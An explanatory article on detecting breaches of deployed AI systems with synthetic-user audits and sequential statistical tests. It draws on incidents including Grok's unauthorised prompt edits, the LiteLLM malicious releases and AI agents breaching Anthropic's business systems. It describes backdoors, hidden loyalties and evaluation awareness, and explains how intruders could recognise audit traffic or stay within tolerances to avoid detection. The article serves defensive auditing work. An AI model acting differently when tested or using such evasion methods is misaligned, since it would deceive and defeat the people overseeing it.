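# Auditing deployed AI systems with synthetic users to detect security breaches

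## What an audit with synthetic users is

An audit with synthetic users checks an AI system already in service. A synthetic user is a program that sends the system inputs like an ordinary customer's and records the answers. The auditor, a separate party or program, runs many synthetic users and compares the answers with a trusted baseline. A difference may indicate a breach, meaning an unauthorised change to the system or unauthorised access to it or its data.

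Website operators have long done something similar, called synthetic monitoring. A script visits an online shop every few minutes, logs in, puts an item in the basket, and alerts an engineer if a step fails. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that monitoring of live software predates modern AI, but that the older tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need. One reason is that a checkout page either loads or doesn't, whereas a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single odd answer proves very little.

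Rao and colleagues split monitoring into six categories, including one for whether a system still works as intended and another for whether it is secure against attack. An audit with synthetic users fits both, since it measures how the system works in order to learn whether someone has attacked it.

### The layers of the audited system

The audit tests the live service as users meet it, and the model is only one part of that service. An attacker may tamper with the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *AI Integrity*, a report from the think tank IAPS, distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. IAPS thinks ordinary evaluations can find a systematic political slant fairly easily. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular phrase or condition triggers the harmful behavior,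 such as writing insecure code. A secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance one person's or group's interests, may need no specific trigger.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. An intruder who can edit it can change the model's behavior without retraining it, and the edit reaches every user at once. Well-intentioned edits show how easily a malicious one could go unnoticed. According to InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, Anthropic made prompt changes to its coding assistant Claude Code that lowered quality by 3%, and the company's tests were too narrow to detect the drop. Staff who used the product also missed it, partly because they were running different builds from the customers.

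Serving software loads the weights onto chips and picks each word of the answer, using settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Routing sends each request to one of many servers, and sometimes to one of several models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in both layers intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. InfoQ (2025) reports that misconfigured servers corrupted output, a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, and a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. These faults were bugs rather than breaches, but the symptoms varied by platform and users' reports pointed to no single cause. A few tampered servers among many normal ones would probably produce a similar pattern.

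A deliberate change to routing can be partial too. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, separate full substitution, where another model answers every request, from dilution, where it answers only a fraction. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, study relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models, and write the resulting answers as a mixture:

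P(live) = (1 − π) · P(reference) + π · P(substitute)

Each P is a probability distribution over the possible answers to a given input, and π is the probability that the request goes to the substitute. At π = 0.05, 19 out of 20 answers are genuine.

The system also includes tools, such as search engines, databases, and programs that run code. An attacker who breaches these tools could feed the model false search results or copy a customer's details to an outside address without changing the model's weights. Miao and colleagues add that a relay can insert hidden prompts, attach its own tools, and alter the model's finished reply.

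The customer receives all of this as text. An auditor with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read outputs, can find that the answers have changed, but Miao and colleagues state explicitly that such a test can't identify by itself which part of the stack is responsible. The test also can't detect a breach that changes no answers, such as a thief copying the weights or reading customers' stored conversations.

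### One audit cycle

An auditor might, for example, test a bank's assistant that handles lost cards and disputed payments. The auditor first produces conversations like those the bank's customers have. Synthetic users then hold these conversations through accounts opened the way a customer opens one. They spread the conversations over the day and the week as real traffic is, because five hundred lost-card queries at three in the morning would stand out to anybody watching. Using customer accounts also means testing the build that customers get, which Anthropic's staff were not doing.

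For every conversation, the auditor records the full text, the time, the account, and whatever the service reported about itself, such as a model name. The auditor then scores the text. A grader, often another language model, can mark each answer for particular faults, or a statistical test can treat the whole batch as a sample from a distribution. The auditor compares the scores with those of a reference model, which is either a trusted copy of the model or a trusted record of its past behaviour. If the difference passes a preset threshold, the auditor raises an alarm. People then repeat the suspicious inputs and check whether the operator made an authorised update that day before searching servers and prompts for an intruder.

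The auditor, its baseline and its logs must be out of reach of whoever committed the breach. Suppose the audit ran on the bank's own servers, under the same administrator's password that the intruder has stolen. The intruder could replace the baseline with answers from the tampered model, so that the comparison no longer showed a difference. They could also delete the records of the alarm, or read the list of audit accounts and exempt those accounts from the tampering. If the grader is another copy of the audited model, loaded from the same files, it has been tampered with too, and its grades can't be trusted.

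IAPS lists tamper-proof logging among the defences that AI infrastructure requires. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) asks "who audits the auditor?" for cases where a separate AI model does the auditing. It also reports that internal teams can usually see the weights and the training pipeline, while outside researchers usually see inputs and outputs. More independent auditors therefore tend to have less access. The people best placed to find a breach work inside the organisation that suffered it, and one of them may be responsible for it.

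The baseline must also come from a source the auditor can trust. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a method for checking which model a coding service is running, takes its reference behaviour from the published weights where these exist and otherwise from the developer's own service. This works against a dishonest reseller but not against an intruder inside the developer, because the developer's service would then be both the reference and the system under audit. To detect such an intruder, the auditor needs answers recorded before the breach or a copy of the weights kept by someone outside the developer.

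### Where realistic inputs come from

The most realistic conversations are ones that people really had. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has a new model write the next reply. OpenAI built this to forecast how an unreleased model will behave, but the same conversations could be used to audit a live one. Their main limit is that only the operator has them. This conflicts with the independence just described, because an intruder who can read the operator's logs could match a replayed conversation with its original. A replayed transcript also can't react to the live system's answers. Once an answer differs from the old one, the customer's next message may no longer make sense, so OpenAI's method regenerates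 only one reply.

Outsiders can use public chat logs. The best known is WildChat, a collection of anonymised conversations from people who agreed to their release in exchange for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat in place of recent traffic, their forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own data. The WildChat forecasts were still informative, even though the conversations were with models as old as GPT-3.5. However, an intruder can also download WildChat, which is a problem for detecting breaches but not for forecasting.

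The remaining option is to have a language model play the customer. The model can respond to what the audited system says and can easily produce many conversations. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested this at Nubank, a bank with many customers in Brazil that uses simulated customers to screen support assistants before release. A hundred conversations took under ten minutes, and the screening caught real faults, including failed tool calls and a serving configuration that lacked the component for reading tool calls.

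The simulated customers wrote too much, however. Customers wrote at most 50 words in 89.0% of real conversations but only 22.4% of simulated ones, and at least 200 words in 0.1% of real conversations but 14.9% of simulated ones. Seven of the bank's domain experts correctly identified 35 of the 50 simulated chats in a mixed set of 100. The exercise also didn't test the assistant's real tools. Nubank answered its tool calls with invented results so that no simulated customer could trigger a real action, such as reissuing a card. An auditor of the live system can't do this, and must either keep to harmless requests or get the operator's help in undoing the effects of the others, which reveals the auditor's accounts to the operator's staff.

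### False alarms, power and sample size

Since a model's answers vary by chance, even an unchanged system will sometimes look changed. A test's false alarm rate is the probability that it flags an unchanged system, and its power is the probability that it flags a changed one. Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises both.

Even when the false alarm rate for one check is small, the chance of a false alarm grows quickly over many checks. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) uses the standard bound: with a false alarm rate of α per check, the chance of at least one false alarm in k independent checks is 1 − (1 − α)^k, which is never more than kα. At α = 1%, an auditor who tests every hour has a 21% chance of a false alarm on any given day and should expect about 88 in a year. Few security teams would keep investigating that many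 properly. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but it also reduces the test's statistical power unless the auditor collects more data.

More data helps only if the baseline is right, as Lu and colleagues found with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B. They ran the genuine model in nine configurations that an honest provider might choose, for instance with reasoning switched on or off, or with a different system prompt. When the audit compared these honest services with the default configuration alone, 68.6% of them failed, but only 1.4% failed when it compared them with all nine. Across their open-weight test settings, the error with the single baseline rose from 23.7% with one batch of tasks to 37.0% with four. The error rose because authorised changes such as switching off reasoning do change the answers, and a larger sample makes any real difference easier to detect, whether or not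 it is a breach. The auditor therefore needs a current list of authorised changes, sent through a channel that an intruder can't write to.

How many conversations are enough? Suppose a tampered system shows some recognisable behaviour in a share p of conversations. One conversation misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

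1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, an audit needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) independent conversations, where p is the chance that the behaviour appears in any one of them. For small p, n is about 3/p. A behaviour that appears in one conversation in 100 needs about 300 conversations, one in 10,000 needs about 30,000, and one in a million needs about 3 million.

Thirty thousand conversations are affordable, but running them through ordinary accounts at an ordinary pace is awkward. At ten conversations per account per day, they would take a month with a hundred accounts.

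The formula also overstates what an audit can detect, because it assumes that one sighting is enough and that the grader never errs. With p at one in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 contains about three true cases. If the grader wrongly flags one clean answer in a thousand, it will add about thirty false ones, and somebody has to read them all. Williams and colleagues allowed for such problems by assuming that OpenAI's search for new kinds of misbehaviour would notice only those with at least ten examples in the sample. With roughly 700,000 conversations, and an overall 5% risk of missing any of up to ten new kinds, the rarest behaviour they could count on finding had a rate of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. If one sighting had been enough, the same sample would have revealed a behaviour as rare as about one in 234,000 with 95% confidence. They also concede that a failure occurring once in 10 million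 conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million, and the formula puts its chance of appearing at just under 10%.

p is the share of the auditor's conversations that show the behaviour, which may differ from the share among real customers' conversations. If a backdoor is triggered only by a phrase that no synthetic user types, p is zero and no sample is large enough to detect it. Partial routing also lowers p. If a substitute model gets one request in twenty and shows a behaviour in one answer in a hundred, that behaviour appears in one answer in 2,000 overall.

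### Telling audit traffic from ordinary traffic

An intruder who can tell the auditor's traffic from everyone else's can push p to zero by answering the auditor honestly and tampering only with the rest. Vadlamani and colleagues give Volkswagen as an example of gamed tests, since its diesel cars detected when they were undergoing an emissions test and ran cleaner during it. Miao and colleagues assume that a hostile relay may similarly inspect each prompt and send suspected probes to the genuine model. A language model may also recognise the test by itself, a tendency known as evaluation awareness, in which case no person needs to sort the traffic.

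Machine-written conversations are hard to make indistinguishable from real ones. Lu and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which looks only at short sequences of letters, on ten leaked audits. It then recognised at least 99.6% of further audits made of synthetic coding tasks, while wrongly flagging 1% of other requests. At Nubank, a rule that flags any conversation with more than 50 words from the customer would catch 77.6% of the simulated conversations and wrongly flag 11.0% of the real ones. This is slightly better than the human experts managed, but the rule works only after a good part of the conversation has taken place.

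Lu and colleagues addressed this by drawing the audit tasks from the same source as the ordinary requests. When they used real bug reports from the same software projects that other users were asking about, the classifier caught at most 1.1% of audits, which is no better than guessing at that false alarm rate, and 300 leaked audits barely improved it. This result covers only the wording of requests. An intruder can also look at when an account was opened, how it pays, where it connects from and whether it ever does anything except ask questions, so a synthetic user has to look ordinary in those respects too. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with inputs chosen to make it fail, depends less on looking like an ordinary user.

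## Real compromises, and what a synthetic user would have seen

How ordinary a synthetic user needs to look depends on what the intruder did, and some breaches do not change the system's answers at all. In three of the incidents below, someone altered or entered an AI company's systems, and in the fourth a service changed by accident. There is no public sign that anyone was auditing with synthetic users during any of them, so the claims below about what such an audit would have found are inferences from the published facts.

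### Grok's system prompt, May 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users who address it in posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up South African politics in replies to unrelated questions. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), it repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" and mentioned an anti-apartheid chant.

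xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, traces this to "an unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt on X at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. X users noticed the odd replies, which anyone could read. xAI published its explanation the next day, but gave no time for when its staff discovered the change or reversed it.

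Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that xAI said someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes, but did not say who. The company promised new checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems miss.

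Synthetic users would very probably have caught this one. Nobody has published the share of replies affected, but if it was one in 20, then 59 unrelated questions would have had a 95% chance of drawing at least one strange reply. An auditor could ask that many in an hour. A grader that only checked whether each reply addressed the question would have flagged a lecture on South Africa under a post about something else, even without knowing what to look for.

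The change applied to the bot on X, so a synthetic user who talked to Grok through another channel with its own system prompt would have received normal answers all day.

An earlier change to Grok would have been much harder to find. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recounts that in February 2025 Grok briefly censored sources that described Musk and President Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. The change affected only questions on a narrow subject. If one realistic conversation in 2,000 touches on that subject, an auditor needs about 6,000 conversations for a 95% chance of asking about it at least once. The symptom would then be a missing source in an otherwise sensible answer. A grader reading that answer alone would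 probably pass it, so the auditor would have to compare it with an earlier answer to the same question.

Even an obvious change in the answers doesn't establish a breach. In July 2025 xAI removed another directive from Grok's prompt after a run of toxic replies, and a synthetic user would have flagged those replies too. To learn whether a directive was a breach, the auditor has to find out who approved it. The published prompts help somewhat, since an outsider can now check whether Grok's behavior fits them. But they don't prove which prompt is running, because an employee who can bypass review to edit the live prompt could leave the GitHub copy unchanged.

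### The LiteLLM releases, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program call language models from many providers. Companies often run it as a proxy, a server that all their model requests pass through. The machine that runs it therefore tends to hold the access keys for several provider accounts, which makes it a good target for key theft.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published a tampered version of the LiteLLM library, 1.82.7, on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), puts the release at 10:39 UTC. A second tampered version, 1.82.8, followed at 10:52.

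The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build process, according to OSV's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. They then appear to have uploaded their versions straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's usual release process on GitHub, according to Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting litellm package* (2026). A customer who read the source code on GitHub would therefore not have seen the malicious code. Snyk describes the payload as a multi-stage credential stealer with a persistent backdoor, which would let the attackers get back into the machine. OSV adds that the code sent the secrets it found to a domain the attackers controlled.

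The malware was discovered because it had a bug. Version 1.82.8 included a type of file that Python runs whenever it starts, whether or not the program uses LiteLLM. According to the security company Integrity360 (2026), this set off a "fork bomb", in which processes keep launching copies of themselves, and crashed a machine. The machine belonged to the research firm FutureSearch, whose staff worked out the cause by 11:48, 69 minutes after the first bad release. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that when they raised the alarm, hundreds of bots spammed the public discussion on GitHub, and someone using the project owner's account closed it as "not planned".

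Accounts differ on how long the packages stayed available. Dholakia and Jaff say PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, while Integrity360 dates the quarantine to 13:38, after nearly three hours. LiteLLM's team and PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers paused new releases while they reviewed their supply chain, then issued a clean version on 30 March from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks. They also published checksums, short fingerprints of each file, so that customers could confirm their copies had not been tampered with. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026), a warning from a Turkish university, relays that customers who ran the official packaged server were not affected, because it pins its components to fixed versions.

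If a bank's assistant had been running on 1.82.7, a synthetic user would probably not have noticed the breach. None of these analyses describes the malware altering a model's replies, so the assistant would have kept answering questions about lost cards as before while the malware stole its keys. With 1.82.8, the server might have crashed, and the synthetic user would then have seen an outage. But an engineer who gets an outage alert will usually restart the server rather than investigate a possible theft. Comparing the installed files with known checksums, or checking which outside addresses the server contacted, would have been a far better test.

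After stealing keys, an attacker may go on to change the system's answers. A proxy like LiteLLM handles every request and reply, so an attacker with a backdoor on that machine could start rewriting them. Stolen administrator credentials might also let the attacker edit a system prompt. An operator who discovers stolen keys therefore has good reason to run more synthetic conversations in the following weeks, even though these could not have revealed the theft itself.

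### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems, October 2026

Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded the security startup Cathedral in 2026. It tested Anthropic under a programme that invites outside researchers to look for vulnerabilities. Its human researchers tried for several days to find a way in and failed. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral then deployed AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. Cathedral told Anthropic in early October, and the story became public on 26 October.

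Cathedral says the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirms the agents accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says they never reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

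The two companies agree on most of that but dispute how serious it was and how Cathedral behaved. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the consequences for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with accepted research practice. Alex Stamos, an outside expert and the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He also thought they exposed a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software vendors, according to Inc. Russia.

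An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) said that the company's monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before the startup's report arrived, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. The company switched off the affected services until their vendors confirmed that they had closed the holes. It also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited them, but its monitoring might have missed other intruders, since by its own account it flagged only some of Cathedral's activity.

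Conversations with Claude would have shown none of this because, according to Anthropic, the intruders never touched the system that produces the answers. The synthetic user's account might have mattered instead, since its name and email address may be in the sales system alongside those of real customers.

### Claude's serving faults, August and September 2025

The serving faults in Anthropic's postmortem are a useful control, because they changed Claude's answers without an attacker. On 5 August, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, at first 0.8%, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

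Users noticed the fault before Anthropic's tests detected it. In early August their complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones, and they became frequent enough to prompt an investigation only towards the end of the month. Anthropic fixed the routing logic on 4 September, a month after the fault began, and had rolled out the fix across most of its platforms by the middle of the month.

Anthropic had been relying on benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. It said the evaluations failed partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so it could make one halfway through a task and still pass. The evaluations were also noisy, and the company's privacy rules kept engineers from studying the failures directly by limiting their access to conversations that users had not reported. One of the remedies Anthropic announced was to run quality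 evaluations continuously on its production systems, which is close to what a synthetic user does.

It would not have been an easy catch even so. Say that 5% of Claude's normal answers to some set of test questions contain a fault, and that 15% of misrouted answers do. (These two rates are invented; Anthropic published no such figures.) In the worst hour the overall fault rate would have been

0.84 × 5% + 0.16 × 15% = 6.6%

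An auditor who knows the normal rate precisely and accepts a 5% false alarm rate needs about 1,300 conversations to distinguish a rate of 6.6% from the normal 5% with 80% power. In early August, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall rate would have been 5.08%, and the same test would have needed about 460,000 conversations. An auditor running a few thousand conversations a day would have missed the fault for most of August and found it around the time users did.

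Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too, so an auditor would have learned much less from ten messages in one conversation than from ten separate conversations.

The corrupted output was far easier to detect because Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in answers to English questions. A model working correctly almost never does this, so a few instances would have been enough to reveal the problem, and a few lines of code could have found them. Anthropic later added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. An intruder who wanted to stay hidden would presumably make a small change in how often the model does something it already does occasionally.

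### Planted records

The edit to Grok's prompt changed its answers, and in principle enough of the right conversations will reveal that kind of breach. Conversations alone don't help detect the LiteLLM malware or Cathedral's agents, which took or read data, but a synthetic user can also carry bait data that could reveal the access.

A honeytoken is a record that no honest person has any reason to use, so any use of it is a warning. Lance Spitzner, a specialist in decoy computer systems, gave the example of a hospital database in his essay *Honeytokens* (2003). The hospital adds a record for a fictitious patient named John F. Kennedy. No doctor needs the file, so an employee who opens it is probably browsing records without permission.

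*Tripwire* (DeBlasio, Savage and colleagues, 2017) used fake customers to detect breaches at websites from the outside. The researchers created email accounts and used each address to register at a single website, with the same password for the site and the mailbox. No one else knew the password, so if a stranger later logged in to the mailbox, the password had almost certainly come from that site. Across more than 2,300 sites, this exposed 19 compromises, one of them at a site with more than 45 million active users. The researchers also kept over 100,000 mailboxes that they never registered anywhere. Nobody broke into any of those, which all but ruled out a leak at the email provider.

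The same method should work for an AI service, though this is an extrapolation. Each synthetic user would sign up with an email address that is used nowhere else and is too random to guess. It could mention a second such address only in conversation, perhaps as the contact for a disputed payment. Mail to the sign-up address would suggest that account records had leaked, and mail to the second address would suggest that stored conversations had. By Anthropic's description, the Cathedral intrusion could have exposed only the sign-up addresses.

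Bait could have exposed the LiteLLM theft only if it had been on the server, for instance as a fake access key among the real ones. Thieves usually try the keys they collect, and using the fake one would have raised an alarm. A synthetic user can't plant anything on the server, so the operator would have to cooperate.

Whether planted accounts catch a theft depends on how much the thief takes and what the thief then does with it. If a thief copies a random share f of the accounts and uses a share u of those copied, the chance that at least one of m planted accounts raises an alarm is

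1 − (1 − f·u)^m

If a thief copies 2% of the accounts and writes to a tenth of those, f·u = 0.002, and the auditor needs about 1,500 planted accounts for a 95% chance of an alarm. If the thief only reads the data, u is zero. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data, so it probably would not have written to any address it found, and a spy may also avoid writing to them, for different reasons. To detect a thief who only reads, the operator must place decoys inside its own systems and log every time someone opens them, as in Spitzner's hospital example.

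The alarm can also come late, since a thief may hold a stolen list for months before using or selling it. And it needs checking before anyone calls it a breach, because an operator that lawfully gave its customer list to a marketing partner would set off the same alarm.

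## A test for changed behaviour, run by an auditor posing as a customer

To catch a change in a system's answers, such as the one that followed the edit to Grok's prompt, an auditor may have to keep testing for months without giving the operator or an intruder a chance to prepare. In a workshop paper, *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) consider a vendor who makes more money from an unsafe model, and an attacker who has broken into an honest vendor and altered its model. Either could defeat an announced inspection by swapping in a clean model until the inspectors leave. They therefore propose that a regulator pose as a consumer and keep testing for as long as the model is in service. With no inspection day to prepare for, the vendor would have to recognise the regulator's prompts one by one, as some providers try to do.

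Over that long a period of testing, false alarms again accumulate across many checks. Richter, He and colleagues (2025) developed a test that avoids this problem in a longer paper of the same title, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. The test needs only black-box access to the audited system and a reference model for comparison.

### Scores and tolerance

The auditor first chooses a behaviour to watch and a function B that scores it from 0 to 1, given a prompt and the model's answer. For toxicity, Richter and colleagues used Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, whose score estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic.

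Since a model's answers vary, each model has a whole distribution of scores. Write P(M) for the reference model's distribution and P(M′) for that of the audited system. The test weighs two hypotheses:

H0: D(P(M), P(M′)) ≤ ε

H1: D(P(M), P(M′)) > ε

D is a distance between the distributions, and the tolerance ε is the largest distance the auditor will ignore. A regulator who has certified one exact model may want ε = 0, so that any change counts. A company that keeps fine-tuning its own model would get constant alarms at that setting, so it needs a larger ε.

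The test compares distributions because averages can hide important differences in behaviour. A model that is always slightly rude can have the same average toxicity as one that is polite in nearly every answer and abusive in a few.

To measure the distance, the auditor uses a small neural network, φ, which converts each score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than ½. If b is the score of the reference model's answer and b′ the score of the audited system's answer to the same prompt, then

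D = the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network of this kind can achieve

If the two distributions are identical, every network averages zero.

### The bet

The auditor measures the evidence as winnings in a betting game. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, round after round, that the network can tell the two sets of scores apart. The betting score for round t is

S(t) = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

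and it multiplies the wealth:

W(t) = W(t−1) × S(t), with W(0) = 1

The auditor raises an alarm when W(t) reaches 1/α, where α is the false alarm rate it will accept. For α = 0.05 the alarm comes at a wealth of 20. One round goes like this:

1. A synthetic user sends the next prompt to the audited system, and the auditor gets the reference model's answer to the same prompt.
2. The auditor scores both answers with B.
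3. The network, as it stood at the end of the previous round, converts the two scores, and the auditor computes S(t).
4. The auditor multiplies its wealth by S(t). If the result is at least 1/α, it stops and reports a change.
5. Otherwise it retrains the network on all the scores so far, choosing the φ with the largest total of log(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)), and goes on to the next prompt.

The network must place its bet before it receives the scores, so the retraining comes last. For the same reason, an auditor that uses recorded answers as its reference can use each answer only once per test.

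If the system has changed by at most ε, the average of φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most ε, whatever the network has learned. The expected betting score is then at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so no betting strategy makes the auditor money on average.

Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a limit on false alarms:

P(W(t) ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

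If 1,000 auditors each test an unchanged system, starting with 1 and stopping if they reach 20, they have 1,000 in total at the start. Because the game is fair at best, their expected total never rises above that. So on average, at most 50 of them, or 5%, can reach 20. This limit holds no matter how many rounds they play. It covers only one run of the test, so an auditor that restarts after an alarm takes on a new risk of up to 5% of a false alarm.

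Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who checks the p-value of an ordinary significance test after every observation, and stops when it looks significant, is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

### A worked example

If α = 0.05 and φ(b) − φ(b′) is exactly 0.1 in every round, then with no tolerance each round multiplies the wealth by 1.1. The wealth is 19.2 after 31 rounds and reaches 21.1 in round 32, which triggers the alarm.

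With a tolerance of ε = 0.05, each round multiplies the wealth by 1.1/e^0.05, or about 1.046, and the test raises the alarm in round 67. The tolerance removes about half of each round's gain, so the alarm takes roughly twice as long as it would without it.

Real scores are much less steady. If the difference alternates between −0.3 and +0.5, it still averages 0.1. With no tolerance, every two rounds multiply the wealth by 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, and the alarm takes 124 rounds. With ε = 0.05, every two rounds multiply it by 1.05/e^0.1 ≈ 0.95, so the wealth shrinks and the alarm never sounds, although the average difference is twice the tolerance.

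The auditor could stake less on each round, but in this example even the best stake loses about 3.5% every two rounds. The paper's appendix wrongly treats "the distance exceeds ε" and "some network can make the wealth grow" as equivalent. They are equivalent only at zero tolerance, where a small enough stake always turns an average advantage into growth. The paper's guarantee of eventual detection also explicitly requires the network to learn to bet profitably, which doesn't happen here. These problems don't add false alarms, but an auditor who sets a tolerance of 0.05 can't count on detecting every change above 0.05.

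### Toxicity experiments

Richter and colleagues tried the test on three open-weight models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B. They removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning it on 50,000 instructions paired with unsafe responses, and saved ten checkpoints of each model. They tested every checkpoint against the original model at α = 0.05 and ε = 0, with 48 runs per checkpoint and up to 2,000 prompts per run.

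Almost 80% of runs on the checkpoints closest to the original raised an alarm within 2,000 prompts, and more distant checkpoints took fewer prompts. When the researchers added random noise to the toxicity scores to imitate a worse grader, detection took longer but eventually reached the same rates. About a fifth of runs on the closest checkpoints missed the change, even though someone had deliberately trained the safety out of the models.

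To measure false alarms, the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, for up to 4,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models, which means at most one false alarm in each model's 24 runs. With so few runs, even a model with no false alarms could have a true rate of nearly 12%. The researchers also compared each of the ten Llama checkpoints with itself and got two false alarms in 240 runs, both for the same checkpoint. The mathematical proof is better evidence for the 5% limit than these counts, though the counts suggest that the code implements the test properly.

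The paper also compares its betting test with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, repeated after every batch of 25 prompts. The repeated standard test raised two false alarms in 24 runs for Llama and two for Gemma, while the betting test raised one for Llama and none for the others. These counts are too small to show much. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives more convincing evidence that repeated testing causes false alarms. Li applied a common industry check to data in which nothing changed. The check re-runs a 5% significance test over a rolling window whenever a new observation arrives, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams.

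### Tolerance for harmless updates

A useful tolerance has to be larger than the effect of a harmless update and smaller than the effect of a breach. Richter and colleagues looked for such a value by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and turning code into text. Every update raised toxicity, though none was intended to affect it. The model trained on turning code into text, detecting stereotypes and rewording sentences was more toxic than a version of Llama the researchers deliberately tuned to refuse less.

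They set the strictest tolerance, ε = 0.0038, by measuring the effect of changing only the sampling settings, for instance raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2. At that tolerance, the test caught all five models in every run of up to 4,000 prompts. They set the loosest at 0.076, the distance to the Llama model that refuses less often. The test caught a model less and less often as ε rose towards that model's estimated distance from the original.

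These distances are hard to estimate. The auditor has to train a network to do it, and for two of the toxic checkpoints the estimate was still rising when the researchers ran out of data. The test flagged one of the five models in three of 24 runs at tolerances where it should have passed. At a true false-alarm rate of 5%, three or more alarms would occur by chance about 12% of the time, but the estimated distance may also have been too low.

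The test succeeded in one translation experiment and failed in another. B was BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The researchers assumed a developer would accept a change as large as the one caused by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the examples raised the average score from 0.168 to 0.177, which gave a tolerance of about 0.007. The test compared Llama with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, and detected the difference in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

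With larger models, the examples made much more difference. They raised the score of Llama 3 70B from 0.079 to 0.121, so the tolerance was 0.060. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123, and in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, the test never distinguished it from Llama without the examples. That is the right result for a developer who cares only about translation quality, but a bad one for an auditor looking for a breach, because the test did not detect that a different company's model had replaced the original. An intruder who knows the tolerance can likewise make any change that stays within it undetected.

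### A breach that begins partway through

In these experiments the model had already changed when the test began. A live service may run unchanged for a year before anyone tampers with it, and with a tolerance above zero, the unchanged rounds reduce the auditor's wealth. If φ(b) and φ(b′) are equal in every round and ε = 0.05, then 1,000 such rounds reduce the wealth from 1 to e^−50. The steady difference of 0.1 that set off an alarm after 67 rounds would then take 1,170 rounds to set one off.

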